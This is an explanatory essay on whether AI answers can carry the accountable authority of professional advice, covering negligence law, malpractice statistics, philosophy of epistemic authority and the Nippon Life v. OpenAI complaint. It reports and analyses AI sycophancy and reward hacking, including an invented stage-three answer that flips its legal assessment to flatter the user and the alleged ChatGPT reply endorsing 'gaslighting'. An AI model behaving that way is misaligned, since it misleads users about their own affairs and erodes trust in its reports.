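# Whether AI-generated professional advice can carry the accountable authority of a qualified expert's opinion

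## What makes a professional's opinion authoritative and accountable

Professional advice is a recommendation or conclusion about a particular person's case, in a field such as medicine, law or finance where giving such advice normally requires a licence. People used to have to see a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser to get it, but they now put many of the same questions to AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. These systems run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text to write fluent answers in ordinary language. Their answers often read much like a professional's written opinion.

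An opinion has accountable authority when others have good reason to rely on it and an identifiable party must answer for it if it is wrong. For example, a patient has good reason to believe a cardiologist's opinion because the cardiologist has trained for years and has examined the patient. The patient also knows who gave the opinion and can complain, demand an explanation or sue if it turns out to be careless.

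An opinion can be worth believing even if no one is accountable for it. A retired surgeon at a dinner party may give an excellent opinion on a friend's knee, but the friend will have little recourse if the surgeon is mistaken. Conversely, the client of a badly trained adviser with good insurance may get some money back, but had little reason to believe the advice. Philosophers discuss the reasons to believe an opinion as "epistemic authority". Liability can add to those reasons, since an adviser who may have to pay for a careless opinion has a motive to take care.

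### Five conditions

A professional's opinion has accountable authority when it meets five conditions.

1. Competence in the field. The adviser knows the subject well enough to be right far more often than the client would be. A dermatologist has looked at thousands of moles and learned from biopsies which ones were cancerous.
2. Knowledge of the particular case. Ibuprofen is a reasonable painkiller for most adults and a bad one for someone with kidney disease. A doctor who has not asked about the patient's kidneys can describe the drug but should not recommend it.
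3. Independence from what the client hopes to hear. A patient with a cold may want antibiotics, and a good doctor will refuse them because they do nothing against a virus. A barrister with a hopeful client and a weak case has to say that the case is weak.
4. Disclosure of grounds and limits. In Thake v Maurice, an English case of the 1980s, a surgeon performed a vasectomy properly and told the couple that it was final. The operation reversed itself naturally, the wife conceived, and the couple recovered damages. The surgeon had operated with skill but had not warned them that this could happen.
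5. Answerability. The adviser must give reasons, face questions and bear consequences. In Ross v Caunters, decided in 1979, English solicitors failed to stop the wrong person from witnessing a will. They had to compensate the woman who lost her inheritance as a result, even though she had never been their client.

Answerability has several parts, and an adviser can meet some without the others. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes a relationship between an actor and a "forum". The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For a doctor, the forum might be the patient, a hospital inquiry, a regulator or a court. An AI system can produce reasons on request and answer follow-up questions. Consequences are harder to impose because a program has no licence or savings to lose, so they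 would have to fall on a company or person behind it.

None of the five conditions requires the opinion to be correct. Competent and careful advisers are sometimes wrong, and the law allows for that.

### How institutions secure the conditions

Clients can rarely check these conditions themselves. Someone choosing a surgeon cannot test the surgeon's knowledge of anatomy, and anyone who could would need the surgeon's opinion less. Institutions do most of the checking instead.

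Professionals must be licensed before they give advice. Professional schools and examining boards test competence, and the law reserves certain work for licence holders, so anyone else who does it commits unauthorized practice. A licence shows that its holder once met a minimum standard but reveals little about how good the holder is today, so regulators can also discipline professionals. In Britain, tribunals can suspend doctors and solicitors or strike them off. NHS Resolution's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) shows that doubts about licensed professionals are fairly common. NHS Resolution handles negligence claims against the health service in England and also advises employers who are worried about a doctor, dentist or pharmacist. It received 1,576 new or reopened requests for such advice in the year to March 2026, 11% more than the year before.

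Once licensed, professionals must meet a standard of care, the level of skill the law expects of a reasonably competent member of the profession. Under the English test for doctors, from Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957), doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. Judges can still overrule a profession's habits, though they seldom do. In a 1984 appeal from Hong Kong, judges held solicitors negligent for completing a mortgage in a way that exposed the lender to fraud, even though almost all local solicitors did the same. The judges reasoned that the solicitors could have guarded against an obvious risk.

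The standard of care governs how carefully the adviser worked, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach. A claimant has to show that the professional owed a duty of care, fell below the standard, and caused harm by doing so. Causation is often especially hard to prove in medicine, because the patient was usually ill already and experts must separate the effects of treatment from those of the disease. A professional who gives wrong advice may therefore have to explain it, but will normally have to pay damages only if carelessness caused the loss.

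Clients also need protection from advisers with conflicting interests. Solicitors owe their clients a duty of loyalty, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, enforced in Nocton v Lord Ashburton (1914). Nocton, a solicitor, advised Lord Ashburton to release part of the property that secured a mortgage. He knew that the remainder would be insufficient security, and Lord Ashburton alleged that Nocton had given the advice for his own benefit. An earlier decision had seemed to limit liability for false statements to outright fraud, but the Lords still held Nocton liable because of the relationship of trust between solicitor and client. This duty also supports independence, because it binds the adviser to the client's interests, which may be very different from the client's hopes.

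For decades afterwards, the courts mostly confined liability for careless words to contracts and relationships of trust. *Mind Your Words*, a newsletter from the law firm Skrine, recounts that the Court of Appeal declined by two to one to go further in 1951. The House of Lords did so in Hedley Byrne v Heller (1964). An advertising agency wanted to know whether one of its customers, Easipower, was creditworthy. Easipower's bank, Heller, gave a favourable reference, Easipower failed, and the agency lost money. Although the agency had no contract with Heller, the Lords said that a duty of care arises when someone with a special skill undertakes to apply it for another person who relies on it. Lord Devlin, one of the judges, included relationships "equivalent to contract" among those that create the duty. *Banker’s Liability for Negligent Reference*, a digest of the case, traces that phrase to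 Nocton.

Lawyers call this an assumption of responsibility. Casual remarks on social occasions do not normally count. In a 1990 case about company auditors, the Lords narrowed the rule. The adviser must typically know what the advice is for, that it will reach this client or a group the client belongs to, and that the client is likely to act on it without checking elsewhere. The client must then act on it and suffer a loss. The agency in Hedley Byrne recovered nothing because Heller had expressly disclaimed responsibility when it gave the reference. Since 1977, legislation has allowed British businesses to disclaim liability for negligence only where the disclaimer is reasonable, and not at all for death or personal injury.

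Duties to disclose have developed alongside liability. Since Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015), British doctors have had to take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and about reasonable alternatives. Since 2014, a statutory duty of candour has also required health service providers to be open with patients when care has caused harm. Individual providers may not always apply this duty well. *Costs of clinical negligence* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, records concerns about this among the people its auditors consulted.

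A right to sue is worth little if the adviser cannot pay, so many professions make insurance compulsory. Solicitors in England must carry it. Hospitals there share an indemnity scheme, and the state took over indemnity for general practitioners in 2019 after the health department found that the price of private cover was hurting recruitment. Most American states, however, do not require lawyers to carry insurance.

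Expert witnesses were immune from suits over their evidence for some 400 years, until the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Jones v Kaney* (2011). After a car hit Paul Jones, his solicitors hired a clinical psychologist, Sue Kaney, who reported that he had post-traumatic stress disorder. The other side's psychiatrist thought he was exaggerating. A judge told the two experts to confer, and Kaney signed a joint statement that Jones did not have the disorder and that she had found him deceitful. Jones settled for much less than he had hoped. He then sued Kaney, alleging that she had prepared the statement negligently.

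The UK Supreme Court let his claim go ahead by five votes to two, without deciding whether Kaney had been careless. The majority reasoned that every wrong should have a remedy unless the public interest requires an exception, and found no good case for one. Experts owe their clients reasonable care and owe the court honest evidence, and the majority saw no conflict between the two. Barristers had lost a similar immunity about a decade earlier, and no wave of vexatious claims had followed.

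The judges disagreed about how liability would affect experts' independence. Lord Brown, in the majority, expected experts to become warier of overstating a client's case at the outset. Lady Hale, dissenting, worried that they would stick to their first opinions for fear of being sued. She and Lord Hope would have left the matter to Parliament. Neither side had empirical evidence, so the case leaves unclear whether the threat of a lawsuit makes experts more or less willing to give opinions their clients don't want.

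### How well the system works in practice

This system works much less consistently than its rules suggest. The best figures come from medicine, where researchers can sample patient files and look for claims that followed.

*Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000) examined 14,700 hospital records from 1992. Nurses screened the records, and doctors then judged whether treatment had injured the patient and whether negligence was more likely than not the cause. They identified 161 negligent injuries. The researchers then searched the files of the main malpractice insurers in both states for claims by the same patients about the same care, and found none in 157 of the 161 cases (97%). They estimated that, among all hospital patients in the two states, 2.5% of negligent injuries led to a claim. The rate was only 3.8% for injuries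 that caused significant or major disability, so the inclusion of minor injuries does not explain why claims were so rare.

An earlier study in New York found a similar result. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched more than 30,000 hospital records from 1984 with statewide claims data. Of 280 patients with injuries caused by negligence, 8 had filed claims, a weighted rate of 1.53%.

In Colorado, Studdert and colleagues found that negligently injured patients who never claimed had seven times the odds of being 75 or older compared with those who did. They also had more than three times the odds of being on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The researchers suggest that such patients may have trouble finding a lawyer.

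Patients also bring claims when there seems to have been no negligence. In the Utah and Colorado sample, the reviewing doctors could find no negligence behind 14 of the 18 claims, though the sample was small and they had only the medical records to go on. A larger review suggests that the system is better at sorting claims once they are made. Doctors who assessed 1,452 closed claims for *Claims, errors, and compensation payments in medical malpractice litigation* (2006) judged that 889 involved injuries due to error. Of those, 73% had ended in payment, while 72% of the claims without error had ended without any. But for every dollar of compensation, another 54 cents went on lawyers, experts, courts and other administration.

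Multiplying the 2.5% chance of a claim by the 73% chance of payment implies that fewer than 2 in 100 negligently injured patients received any money. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different samples, years and definitions of error, but it would have to be very far off to change the conclusion that few of these patients were paid.

In England, where the data are more recent, the health service reports about 2.4 million patient safety incidents a year, according to the National Audit Office. Some 70% cause no harm, while about 0.5%, or roughly 12,000, result in severe harm or death. Patients brought 14,428 new claims in 2024–25. Many incidents involve no negligence, so these figures cannot be used to calculate what share of wronged patients claim, although NHS Resolution describes claims as "only a fraction of incidents".

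Claimants in England also wait an average of almost five years between the incident and the end of the claim. In 2024–25, 48% of claims closed without damages, and on claims worth £25,000 or less, legal costs came to 3.7 times the compensation. Legal Futures' *NHS bill for legal costs flatlines* reported that only 16 claims went to trial in 2025–26 and that claimants won damages in six. An explanation can be as hard to get as the money, and people consulted by the National Audit Office said that patients often feel compelled to consider legal action to get answers.

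Liability is still a real threat. English health service schemes paid claimants £2.43 billion in damages in 2025–26. The American Medical Association's *For 7th straight year, medical liability insurance premiums climb* reports that 28.7% of US doctors surveyed in 2024 had faced at least one claim during their careers, down from 42.2% in 2007–08. The association, which represents doctors, argues that the risk of being sued encourages defensive medicine and raises costs.

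An AI system should be compared with this record, not with an ideal in which every careless opinion leads to compensation. The human baseline is low for compensation but higher in other respects: patients can usually find out who treated them, a regulator can stop that person from practising without a lawsuit, and a fund is normally available to pay successful claims. These figures come entirely from health care, so the clients of careless lawyers and financial advisers may do better or worse.

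### How training shapes an AI system's answers

Licensing boards and courts can hold people accountable when those people have something to lose. A language model's answers depend largely on how its developers trained it, and judging those answers requires three terms from model training.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Typically, raters compare pairs of answers to the same question, and developers train a second model to predict which answer the raters will prefer. The first model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly.

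Sycophancy fails the condition of independence because it means changing an assessment, without a factual reason, to suit what the user wants to hear. A chatbot is sycophantic if it calls a contract clause risky and then calls it fine after learning that the user has already signed.

Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted the score to measure. If raters tend to favour answers that sound certain and cite sources, a model can score well by giving such answers, whether or not the advice is right.

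## Deciding what kind of authority an AI answer could have

A user who knows how developers train an AI system still has to decide how much weight to give its answers. Philosophers have long debated how far to believe human experts, and some have recently extended the debate to AI. They ask whether a system can be in a good enough position to know the truth that a user should believe it. They also ask whether anyone vouches for its answers as a doctor vouches for a diagnosis.

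### Whether an AI system can be an epistemic authority

*Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) defines an epistemic authority by its relation to a particular person. Someone or something is an epistemic authority for you, in a given domain and at a given time, if you correctly believe that it is able and prepared to help you reach a goal such as knowledge or understanding. It must have this ability because it is in a substantially better position than you to know the truth in that domain. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this definition to AI systems.

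If one person is right 80% of the time and another 78%, Jäger would not normally call the first an authority for the second, because the gap is too small. Authority also depends on who is asking. A grandmother can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe without being an expert on fish. Even a brilliant specialist is not an authority for a patient if they cannot explain anything to that patient. Authority can also lapse. If a doctor whose advice used to be sensible tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority. An AI system's status as an authority could change just as abruptly when its developer replaces the underlying model.

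The definition also requires S's belief to be correct, so a fluent but unreliable chatbot is not an authority, however much its users trust it.

Philosophers disagree about whether an authority needs a mind. On belief-based accounts, an authority must hold beliefs and be able to communicate the reasons for its judgements, whereas on functionalist accounts it only has to be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, sets out the belief-based argument against AI authority: an authority knows or understands much more than a novice, knowing and understanding require beliefs, and language models have none, so they cannot be authorities.

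A few philosophers resist this argument by saying that language models do have beliefs. Rico Hauswald, who made an influential case for "artificial epistemic authorities" in 2025, instead changes the definition of authority. According to Mizrahi, Hauswald thinks that deferring to a model means treating its outputs as signs of the truth strong enough to justify believing what they suggest. On this view, the outputs must be reliably related to the truth, but the model need not believe anything.

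Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this definition makes a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age, which reduces authority to reliability. The objection is fair as a point about the word. But a chatbot, unlike a tree, can take a question in the user's own words and respond to a follow-up, so it comes closer to Jäger's requirement that an authority be able and prepared to help. Bell would rather leave the definitions alone and reason about AI systems as if they were human informants, while watching for places where the comparison fails. Questions about track record and bias carry over well, but questions about sincerity and arguments that depend on the informant having something to lose do not.

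Lange gives four reasons to think that some AI systems qualify as authorities:

- They already provide helpful information and advice in roles that used to require human experts.
- In some areas they make fewer errors than the experts do.
- The gap between system and user resembles the gap between expert and layperson, since a model can detect patterns that no human could.
- Their reasoning is hard for outsiders to follow, as an expert's often is.

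Of these reasons, only a better record gives a user grounds to believe the system, because charlatans also play the expert's role and are hard to follow. Lange adds that the belief-based accounts must be mistaken because AI systems so plainly seem to serve as authorities already. This argument is even weaker, because it shows at most that people treat the systems as authorities, and on Jäger's definition people can be wrong about what is an authority.

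Lange is more cautious about actual products, concluding that few current systems qualify. At a minimum, a system must show sustained accuracy in its domain, someone must keep checking its reliability, and users must be able to tell when they have reason to doubt it. Narrow medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation come closest. Models have improved a good deal since 2025, but a better model by itself meets only the accuracy requirement. The people who deploy it must provide the checks and warnings.

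Other philosophers deny that AI can have expertise. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that an expert must understand the subject and exercise intellectual abilities, and that AI systems do neither, however accurate their predictions. *New Publication*, a summary from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, adds that AI systems, including language models, can hold only "weak authority in certain contexts". Ferrario and colleagues do think that a person who properly uses an AI system can form a "hybrid" agent with it, and that this agent can be both an expert and an authority.

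The authority an AI answer could have depends largely on what understanding adds to accuracy. A doctor who understands why a drug works can see that an unusual patient should not take it, even if no guideline mentions the combination. If AI systems lack this ability, they should do noticeably worse than doctors on unfamiliar cases, which researchers can test. If a system handled those cases equally well, the argument that it lacks understanding would still be relevant to whether we should call it an expert, but it would give a patient little reason to disbelieve the system. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, make a similar distinction. They say that comparing AI with experts was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also say that something can be both an instrument and an expert.

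The functionalist account is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer because it concerns things people can measure, whereas there is no agreed test for whether a language model has beliefs.

### How far a user should defer

If an AI system qualifies as an authority, a user who disagrees with it could either drop their own view entirely or weigh it against the system's.

The philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski hold that an authority's belief should replace a layperson's own reasons, not simply be added to them, a view known as preemption. Their main argument is that if the authority has a better track record than you, you will be right most often by always following it, and mixing in any of your own judgement will make you right less often.

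An example with numbers shows how far this argument goes. A tenant wants to know whether a lease allows them to leave early, and the answer is either yes or no. Suppose an AI system answers such questions correctly 90% of the time and the tenant does so 70% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the tenant is no more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong. There are four possibilities:

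| | Tenant right | Tenant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 63% (they agree) | 27% (they disagree) |
| **AI wrong** | 7% (they disagree) | 3% (they agree) |

The two disagree 34% of the time. When they do, the AI is right about 79% of the time (0.27/0.34), so Raz and Zagzebski are correct that the tenant should side with it. A tenant who always does so will be right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for one who settles disagreements by tossing a coin.

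The tenant's own view still contains useful information. When the two agree, the shared answer is right with probability 0.63/0.66, or about 95%. A tenant who discarded their own view would be 90% confident in both situations, which is too low when the AI agrees and too high when it does not. Katherine Dormandy, a critic of preemption whose argument Jäger sets out, argues more generally that an authority's belief together with an independent reason makes a conclusion more probable than the authority's belief does alone. The difference can affect whether the tenant pays a solicitor to read the lease, which may be justified by the one-in-five chance of error when they and the AI disagree but not by the one-in-twenty chance when they agree.

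These figures depend on the AI's and the tenant's errors being independent. If the AI is instead wrong only on questions that the tenant also gets wrong, perhaps because they share the same popular misconception, they agree in 80 of every 100 cases and are right in 70 of those 80, or 87.5%. The AI would then be slightly less likely to be right when the tenant agrees with it than it is on average, so agreement should not reassure the tenant at all.

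Now suppose the tenant remembers a letter in which the landlord agreed to an early exit. The AI hasn't seen it. Letters like this point to the right answer 95% of the time, and the tenant sets aside their earlier hunch to keep the sum simple. The AI is right and the letter misleading with probability 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045. The AI is wrong and the letter right with probability 0.1 × 0.95, or 0.095. The probability that the AI is right falls to 0.045/0.14, or about 32%, so the tenant should go with the letter. Even 32% is an overestimate, because it assumes that the AI is still 90% accurate when it lacks a decisive document.

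Weaker reasons can also add up. A fact that pointed the right way only 80% of the time would not outweigh the AI by itself. Combined with the tenant's own 70% judgement, it would lower the AI's chance of being right to about 49%, if the fact, the tenant's judgement and the AI's answer were independent.

Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* answers the case of the letter by defending a narrower version of the preemption view that Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann developed. In this version, the authority's opinion displaces only evidence within its own domain, and only if the layperson has no reason to think that the authority ignored that evidence. The letter would therefore still count. Hexsel argues that the authority has probably weighed the rest of the evidence better than the layperson could, so giving that evidence further weight would move the layperson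 away from the more accurate opinion.

The worry about double counting is reasonable. If the AI has already considered the clause that made the tenant hopeful, the tenant's opinion is not independent of the AI's, and 79% may be too low. Jäger is not persuaded that this rescues preemption, since learning that an authority relies on the same reason as you is itself new information. Hexsel is more convincing about overconfidence. Laypeople are often sure and mistaken, sometimes because they know so little about the subject, so it is risky for them to defer except when they are sure the authority is wrong.

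The main alternative to preemption is the total evidence view, which Dormandy, Jennifer Lackey and others have defended. On this view, the layperson gives an authority's verdict a lot of weight but considers it together with their other reasons. Lange applies this view to AI and argues that three familiar objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI system.

First, authorities miss things. Jäger retells a story about Bocheński, a trainee pilot who carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, without explaining why. Bocheński could not tell whether the instructor had considered his reasons. Lange thinks that if an AI system has a good record and its reasoning is hidden, users will assume it has already taken account of whatever they know. There is some evidence of such uncritical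 trust. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a 2022 study by Kapania and colleagues found that users in India often treated AI judgements as correct and safe regardless of the stakes. Unlike Bocheński, though, chatbot users can supply the missing fact and ask again.

Lackey objects that preemption can trap people in bad communities. Someone raised among extremists will choose extremists as authorities and then, following the rule, discard any doubts. Jäger replies that such leaders are not authorities under his definition, because they are not in a better position to know. This is true but of little help to followers who cannot tell the difference. Lange expects AI to make this problem worse, since algorithms can shape what users see and the systems show none of the hesitation or incoherence that reveals a bad expert. This describes a news feed or an image classifier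 better than a chatbot, which does express doubt and sometimes contradicts itself. However, a chatbot's doubts are useful only if they appear when the answer is more likely to be wrong.

The last objection is that preemption requires people to stop relying on good reasons of their own. A human expert can usually offer other reasons in return. Lange points out that many AI systems return only a verdict, so a doctor who defers to one may end up with a diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan led to it. Chatbots differ here too, because they give reasons on request. Those reasons may not describe how the system reached its answer, but a user can still check them, for example by reading the clause of a lease that the chatbot cites.

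Lange concludes that users should normally defer to an AI system that has qualified as an authority, but should withhold or revisit that deference under any of four conditions:

1. Domain mismatch. The question falls outside the area in which the system has been validated.
2. Undermined reliability. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. Conflicting authority. A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
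4. Novel evidence. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The conditions are sensible but hard for a layperson to apply. Good results on English leases are weak evidence that a system is reliable on Scottish ones, and a tenant may not realise that the law differs. A second chatbot may disagree with the first, but if both were trained on similar text, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The fourth condition could arise in almost any personal question, because a general-purpose chatbot often has only the information the user provides. The tenant may have the landlord's letter but not know that it matters. A good solicitor would ask about it, and a designer who wants users to defer safely should build a system that prompts them for such documents.

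In practice, Lange's rule is close to Constantin and Grundmann's. Under both, the layperson should follow the authority in ordinary cases and speak up about evidence the authority has missed. The rules differ mainly over how confident the layperson should be afterwards. That difference disappears when the layperson has no relevant knowledge, and some critics of preemption accept that such a person may simply adopt the view of a highly reliable authority.

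### Whether anyone vouches for the answer

A solicitor who tells a client "you can leave in June" gives the client their word as well as evidence about the lease. Philosophers who hold the assurance view of testimony think this affects what the client should believe. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, argues that a speaker who tells someone something explicitly assumes responsibility for its truth, which gives the listener a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, describes telling as an invitation to trust the speaker, and holds that the listener gains a reason to believe just by understanding the invitation.

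The best argument for the assurance view concerns how people can respond when someone challenges their beliefs. Nickel explains in *Assurance views of testimony* that a person who believes something on a friend's word can "pass the buck" to the friend, who then has to justify it. Not every confident statement gives the speaker this responsibility. For example, a student who answers an exam question is not inviting the examiner to rely on the answer. A language model's answer is somewhat like the student's, since training rewards the model for answers that score well.

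Critics reply that a sincere speaker who takes responsibility for a statement can still be wrong, and Nickel accepts that a verbal guarantee is no help if the speaker is lying, careless or incompetent. But an assurance can still help the listener in two ways. It gives speakers a motive to check first, as the threat of liability does. Speakers can also adjust what they say to the listener's needs. Someone who would happily eat three-day-old leftovers might not assure a friend recovering from food poisoning that the food is safe.

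It is doubtful that a language model can give this kind of assurance. On most accounts, testimony requires an intention to communicate, and Bell thinks we should presume for now that AI systems have no such mental states. Williams and Bayne argue in *Chatting with Bots* (2024) that we should take seriously the idea that chatbots can make assertions, but that the objections to it are also weighty. Ori Freiman's term *AI-testimony*, coined in 2024, avoids the issue by covering outputs that people experience much as they do human testimony, whether or not there is an intention behind them. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) is similarly practical and holds that language models can transmit knowledge, but in a different way from human speakers.

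Even a model that could make assertions would have trouble taking responsibility for them, because it has nothing of its own to lose and can withdraw an answer without consequence. Koskinen (2023) notes in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that philosophers of science commonly distinguish trust from mere reliance and think trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. On that view, people can rely on an AI system but cannot properly trust it.

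Mizrahi goes further and argues that language models cannot be epistemic authorities at all if they cannot take responsibility for their outputs. The retired surgeon at the dinner party is a counterexample. The argument shows that a model cannot vouch for its answers, but leaves open whether they are worth believing.

An AI company could instead vouch for its system's answers by committing in advance to stand behind those on certain kinds of question. Organisations often stand behind statements that no senior person has read, such as letters from a bank's branch staff to its customers. To count as an assurance in Moran's sense, the company's commitment would have to cover the truth of each answer. A promise that 95% of answers about tax are correct would be useful evidence, but the company would not be vouching for the answer that a particular taxpayer received. A company that tells users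 to check everything themselves has declined to vouch for any answer, much as Heller did when it disclaimed responsibility for its credit reference. Whether the law would still hold the company responsible is a separate question.

Some philosophers think that belief requires none of this, because reliability is enough. People believe a thermometer without supposing that it has given them its word. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) hold that an AI system can likewise produce justified outputs without understanding or intention if it reliably tracks the truth. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) qualifies this view by observing that people do not usually treat calculators, clocks and measuring instruments as authorities in the way they treat doctors. They learn from experience how far to trust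 each device, and a technology can be a legitimate authority for a task when people understand well enough what it can and cannot do.

Instruments also depend on people who check them. Jäger suggests that instruments' authority may derive from that of the people whose knowledge produced them. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, gives the example "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". This sentence might come from a calibrated laboratory test, with logs and reference standards that would expose an error, or from a language model working only from text, which produces the figure because such figures are common in similar reports. The sentence means the same thing and could be true in both cases, but only the laboratory has a way of catching a mistake. A model that can look up records or run calculations is better placed, but only on questions those tools can settle.

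The comparison with instruments therefore supports believing an AI system that people have tested and still check on the kind of question at hand, but it does not give the user anyone else who must justify the answer. If the landlord disputes the tenant's right to leave, a tenant who relied on a solicitor can ask the solicitor to justify the advice. With a chatbot, the tenant must either find the justification in the lease or, as a laboratory would with its calibration log, show that the system is reliable on such questions, which few tenants could do.

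## Deciding whether an answer is information or professional advice

A tenant who asks a chatbot about leaving a lease early might get an explanation of how early-termination clauses work or an opinion on whether their own lease lets them leave. The law treats the explanation as general information, which almost anyone may give, and the opinion as professional advice, which normally requires a licence.

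Advice also creates duties that information does not. In Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe (1980), a lawyer met a woman once and told her he did not think she had a malpractice claim. By the time she consulted someone else, it was too late to sue. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a verdict against him and his firm. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) explains that the court held that a lawyer-client relationship arises whenever someone seeks and receives legal advice from a lawyer in circumstances where a reasonable person would rely on it. The lawyer's opinion on her case was enough to create that relationship, even though he had drafted nothing.

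People who get legal advice from an AI system may not get the protections that come with a lawyer's advice. *Designed to Cross*, a March 2026 Stanford Law School essay by the lawyer Eran Kahana, describes two court decisions from the same day that February. In United States v. Heppner, a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover documents a criminal defendant had produced with Claude. The judge reasoned that privilege requires a relationship with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can be disciplined. A judge in Michigan protected material that a woman representing herself had produced with ChatGPT's help, but only as her own preparation for the case.

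### The four stages

Kahana has been trying since 2011 to separate information from advice in software's answers. That year, Kahana imagined a car buyer asking Siri, Apple's voice assistant, whether a used car's warranty was reasonable. Siri replied that the warranty was similar to those of thirteen other dealers and that the buyer would not find a better deal nearby. In 2012, Kahana concluded that software crosses an "uncrossable threshold" when it moves from comparative information to a legal conclusion tailored to the user's situation. Siri's answer came close to that threshold, but it was useful, and no car buyer would have paid a lawyer for the comparison.

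In Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree*, a later essay from 2026, Kahana divides the path from information to advice into four stages. Suppose someone settled a disability claim in an American federal court, signed a release giving up all further claims, and saw the court dismiss the case "with prejudice", meaning for good. They now ask a chatbot whether they can reopen it. Here is an invented answer for each stage:

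1. Tailoring an explanation. "A release is a contract to give up claims. A federal court can still reopen a dismissed case under Rule 60(b), for reasons such as new evidence or fraud by the other side. Requests on those grounds must come within a year."
2. Applying the rule to the user's case. "Your release covers this claim, and you haven't described any fraud or new evidence. A court would probably refuse to reopen your case."
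3. Changing the assessment to suit the user. The user says they feel cheated and are sure they can reopen the case, but adds no new facts. "You're right. You have a strong argument for reopening it."
4. Recommending action or drafting a document. "File a Rule 60(b) motion this week. Here is a draft for you to sign."

Kahana places the legal threshold at stage two. Illinois courts define the practice of law as advising clients and acting for them in matters connected with the law, and preparing court papers. Under this definition, predicting the outcome of the user's own case is advice and drafting the motion is also legal practice, whether or not the system flattered the user.

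Sycophancy, which appears at stage three, makes advice worse but no more "legal", and a conversation can move from applying the rule to drafting a document without it. Kahana includes it because it can turn an explanation into an endorsement, after which a user may want something to file. In the example, the stage-two answer is correct and the most useful of the four, yet a person would need a licence to give it. Anyone classifying an answer should therefore ask whether it reaches a conclusion about the user's case, and separately whether that conclusion is good.

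Personalization makes it hard to tell information from professional advice. Even an explanation of general rules depends on the user's facts, because the system has to decide which rules to explain. Users may also apply the rules to their own case. If someone says that their lawyer made them sign a blank page, and the system replies that courts can set aside agreements obtained by coercion, they will probably conclude that their own agreement can be set aside.

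A rough test for information is whether a sentence would be equally true for someone in different circumstances. "Requests based on new evidence must come within a year" would be, so it counts as information. "You have missed the deadline" depends on the person's own dates, so it counts as advice, even though the system only has to compare dates to work it out. A rule that let a chatbot state the deadline but not calculate whether it had passed would protect hardly anyone.

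Kahana seems aware of this difficulty. *Designed to Cross* called for hard-coded refusals of all tailored legal conclusions. *Designed to Agree* still supports such refusals but warns that refusing at stage two would block a "harmless personalized explanation", often the only legal help available to people who cannot afford a lawyer. Kahana would instead have the system slow down before it recommends action or drafts a document, and send the user to a lawyer when the stakes are high. This design is sensible but fits poorly with a legal threshold at stage two, because if applying a rule to someone's case counts as practising law, a system that does so carefully is still practising law. If applying the rule is harmless, the Illinois definition is too broad.

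### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

A federal court in Chicago may have to decide how to distinguish information from professional advice. In March 2026 an American subsidiary of a Japanese insurer sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The facts come mainly from the complaint (Nippon Life, 2026), and no court has yet tested its allegations about ChatGPT.

Graciela Dela Torre had long-term disability insurance from Nippon through her employer. Nippon approved her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in 2019, then stopped paying in November 2021 after deciding she no longer counted as disabled under the policy. She sued, and on 2 January 2024 the two sides signed a settlement in which she accepted a payment and released Nippon from all claims connected with the policy. The court dismissed her case with prejudice later that month.

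A year later Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer, Kevin Probst, that the settlement might have resulted from errors or missing documents. He rejected this on 7 January 2025 and reminded her that she had signed a release and could not reopen the case. Nippon alleges that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted (manipulated into doubting her own judgement). ChatGPT allegedly answered that the letter invalidated her feelings, dismissed her perspective and deflected responsibility, and that this was gaslighting. She then fired her lawyers.

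Kahana argues that ChatGPT crossed from information into professional advice when it told Dela Torre that her lawyer's advice was wrong. In describing this exchange, the complaint alleges only that ChatGPT commented on the tone and motives of the lawyer's letter, which any friend could do without a licence. Nippon also paraphrases the conversation, so readers cannot tell whether ChatGPT would have judged the letter differently if Dela Torre had seemed happy with it. Most of the answer's harm may have been that she lost the one adviser who had correctly told her the case was closed.

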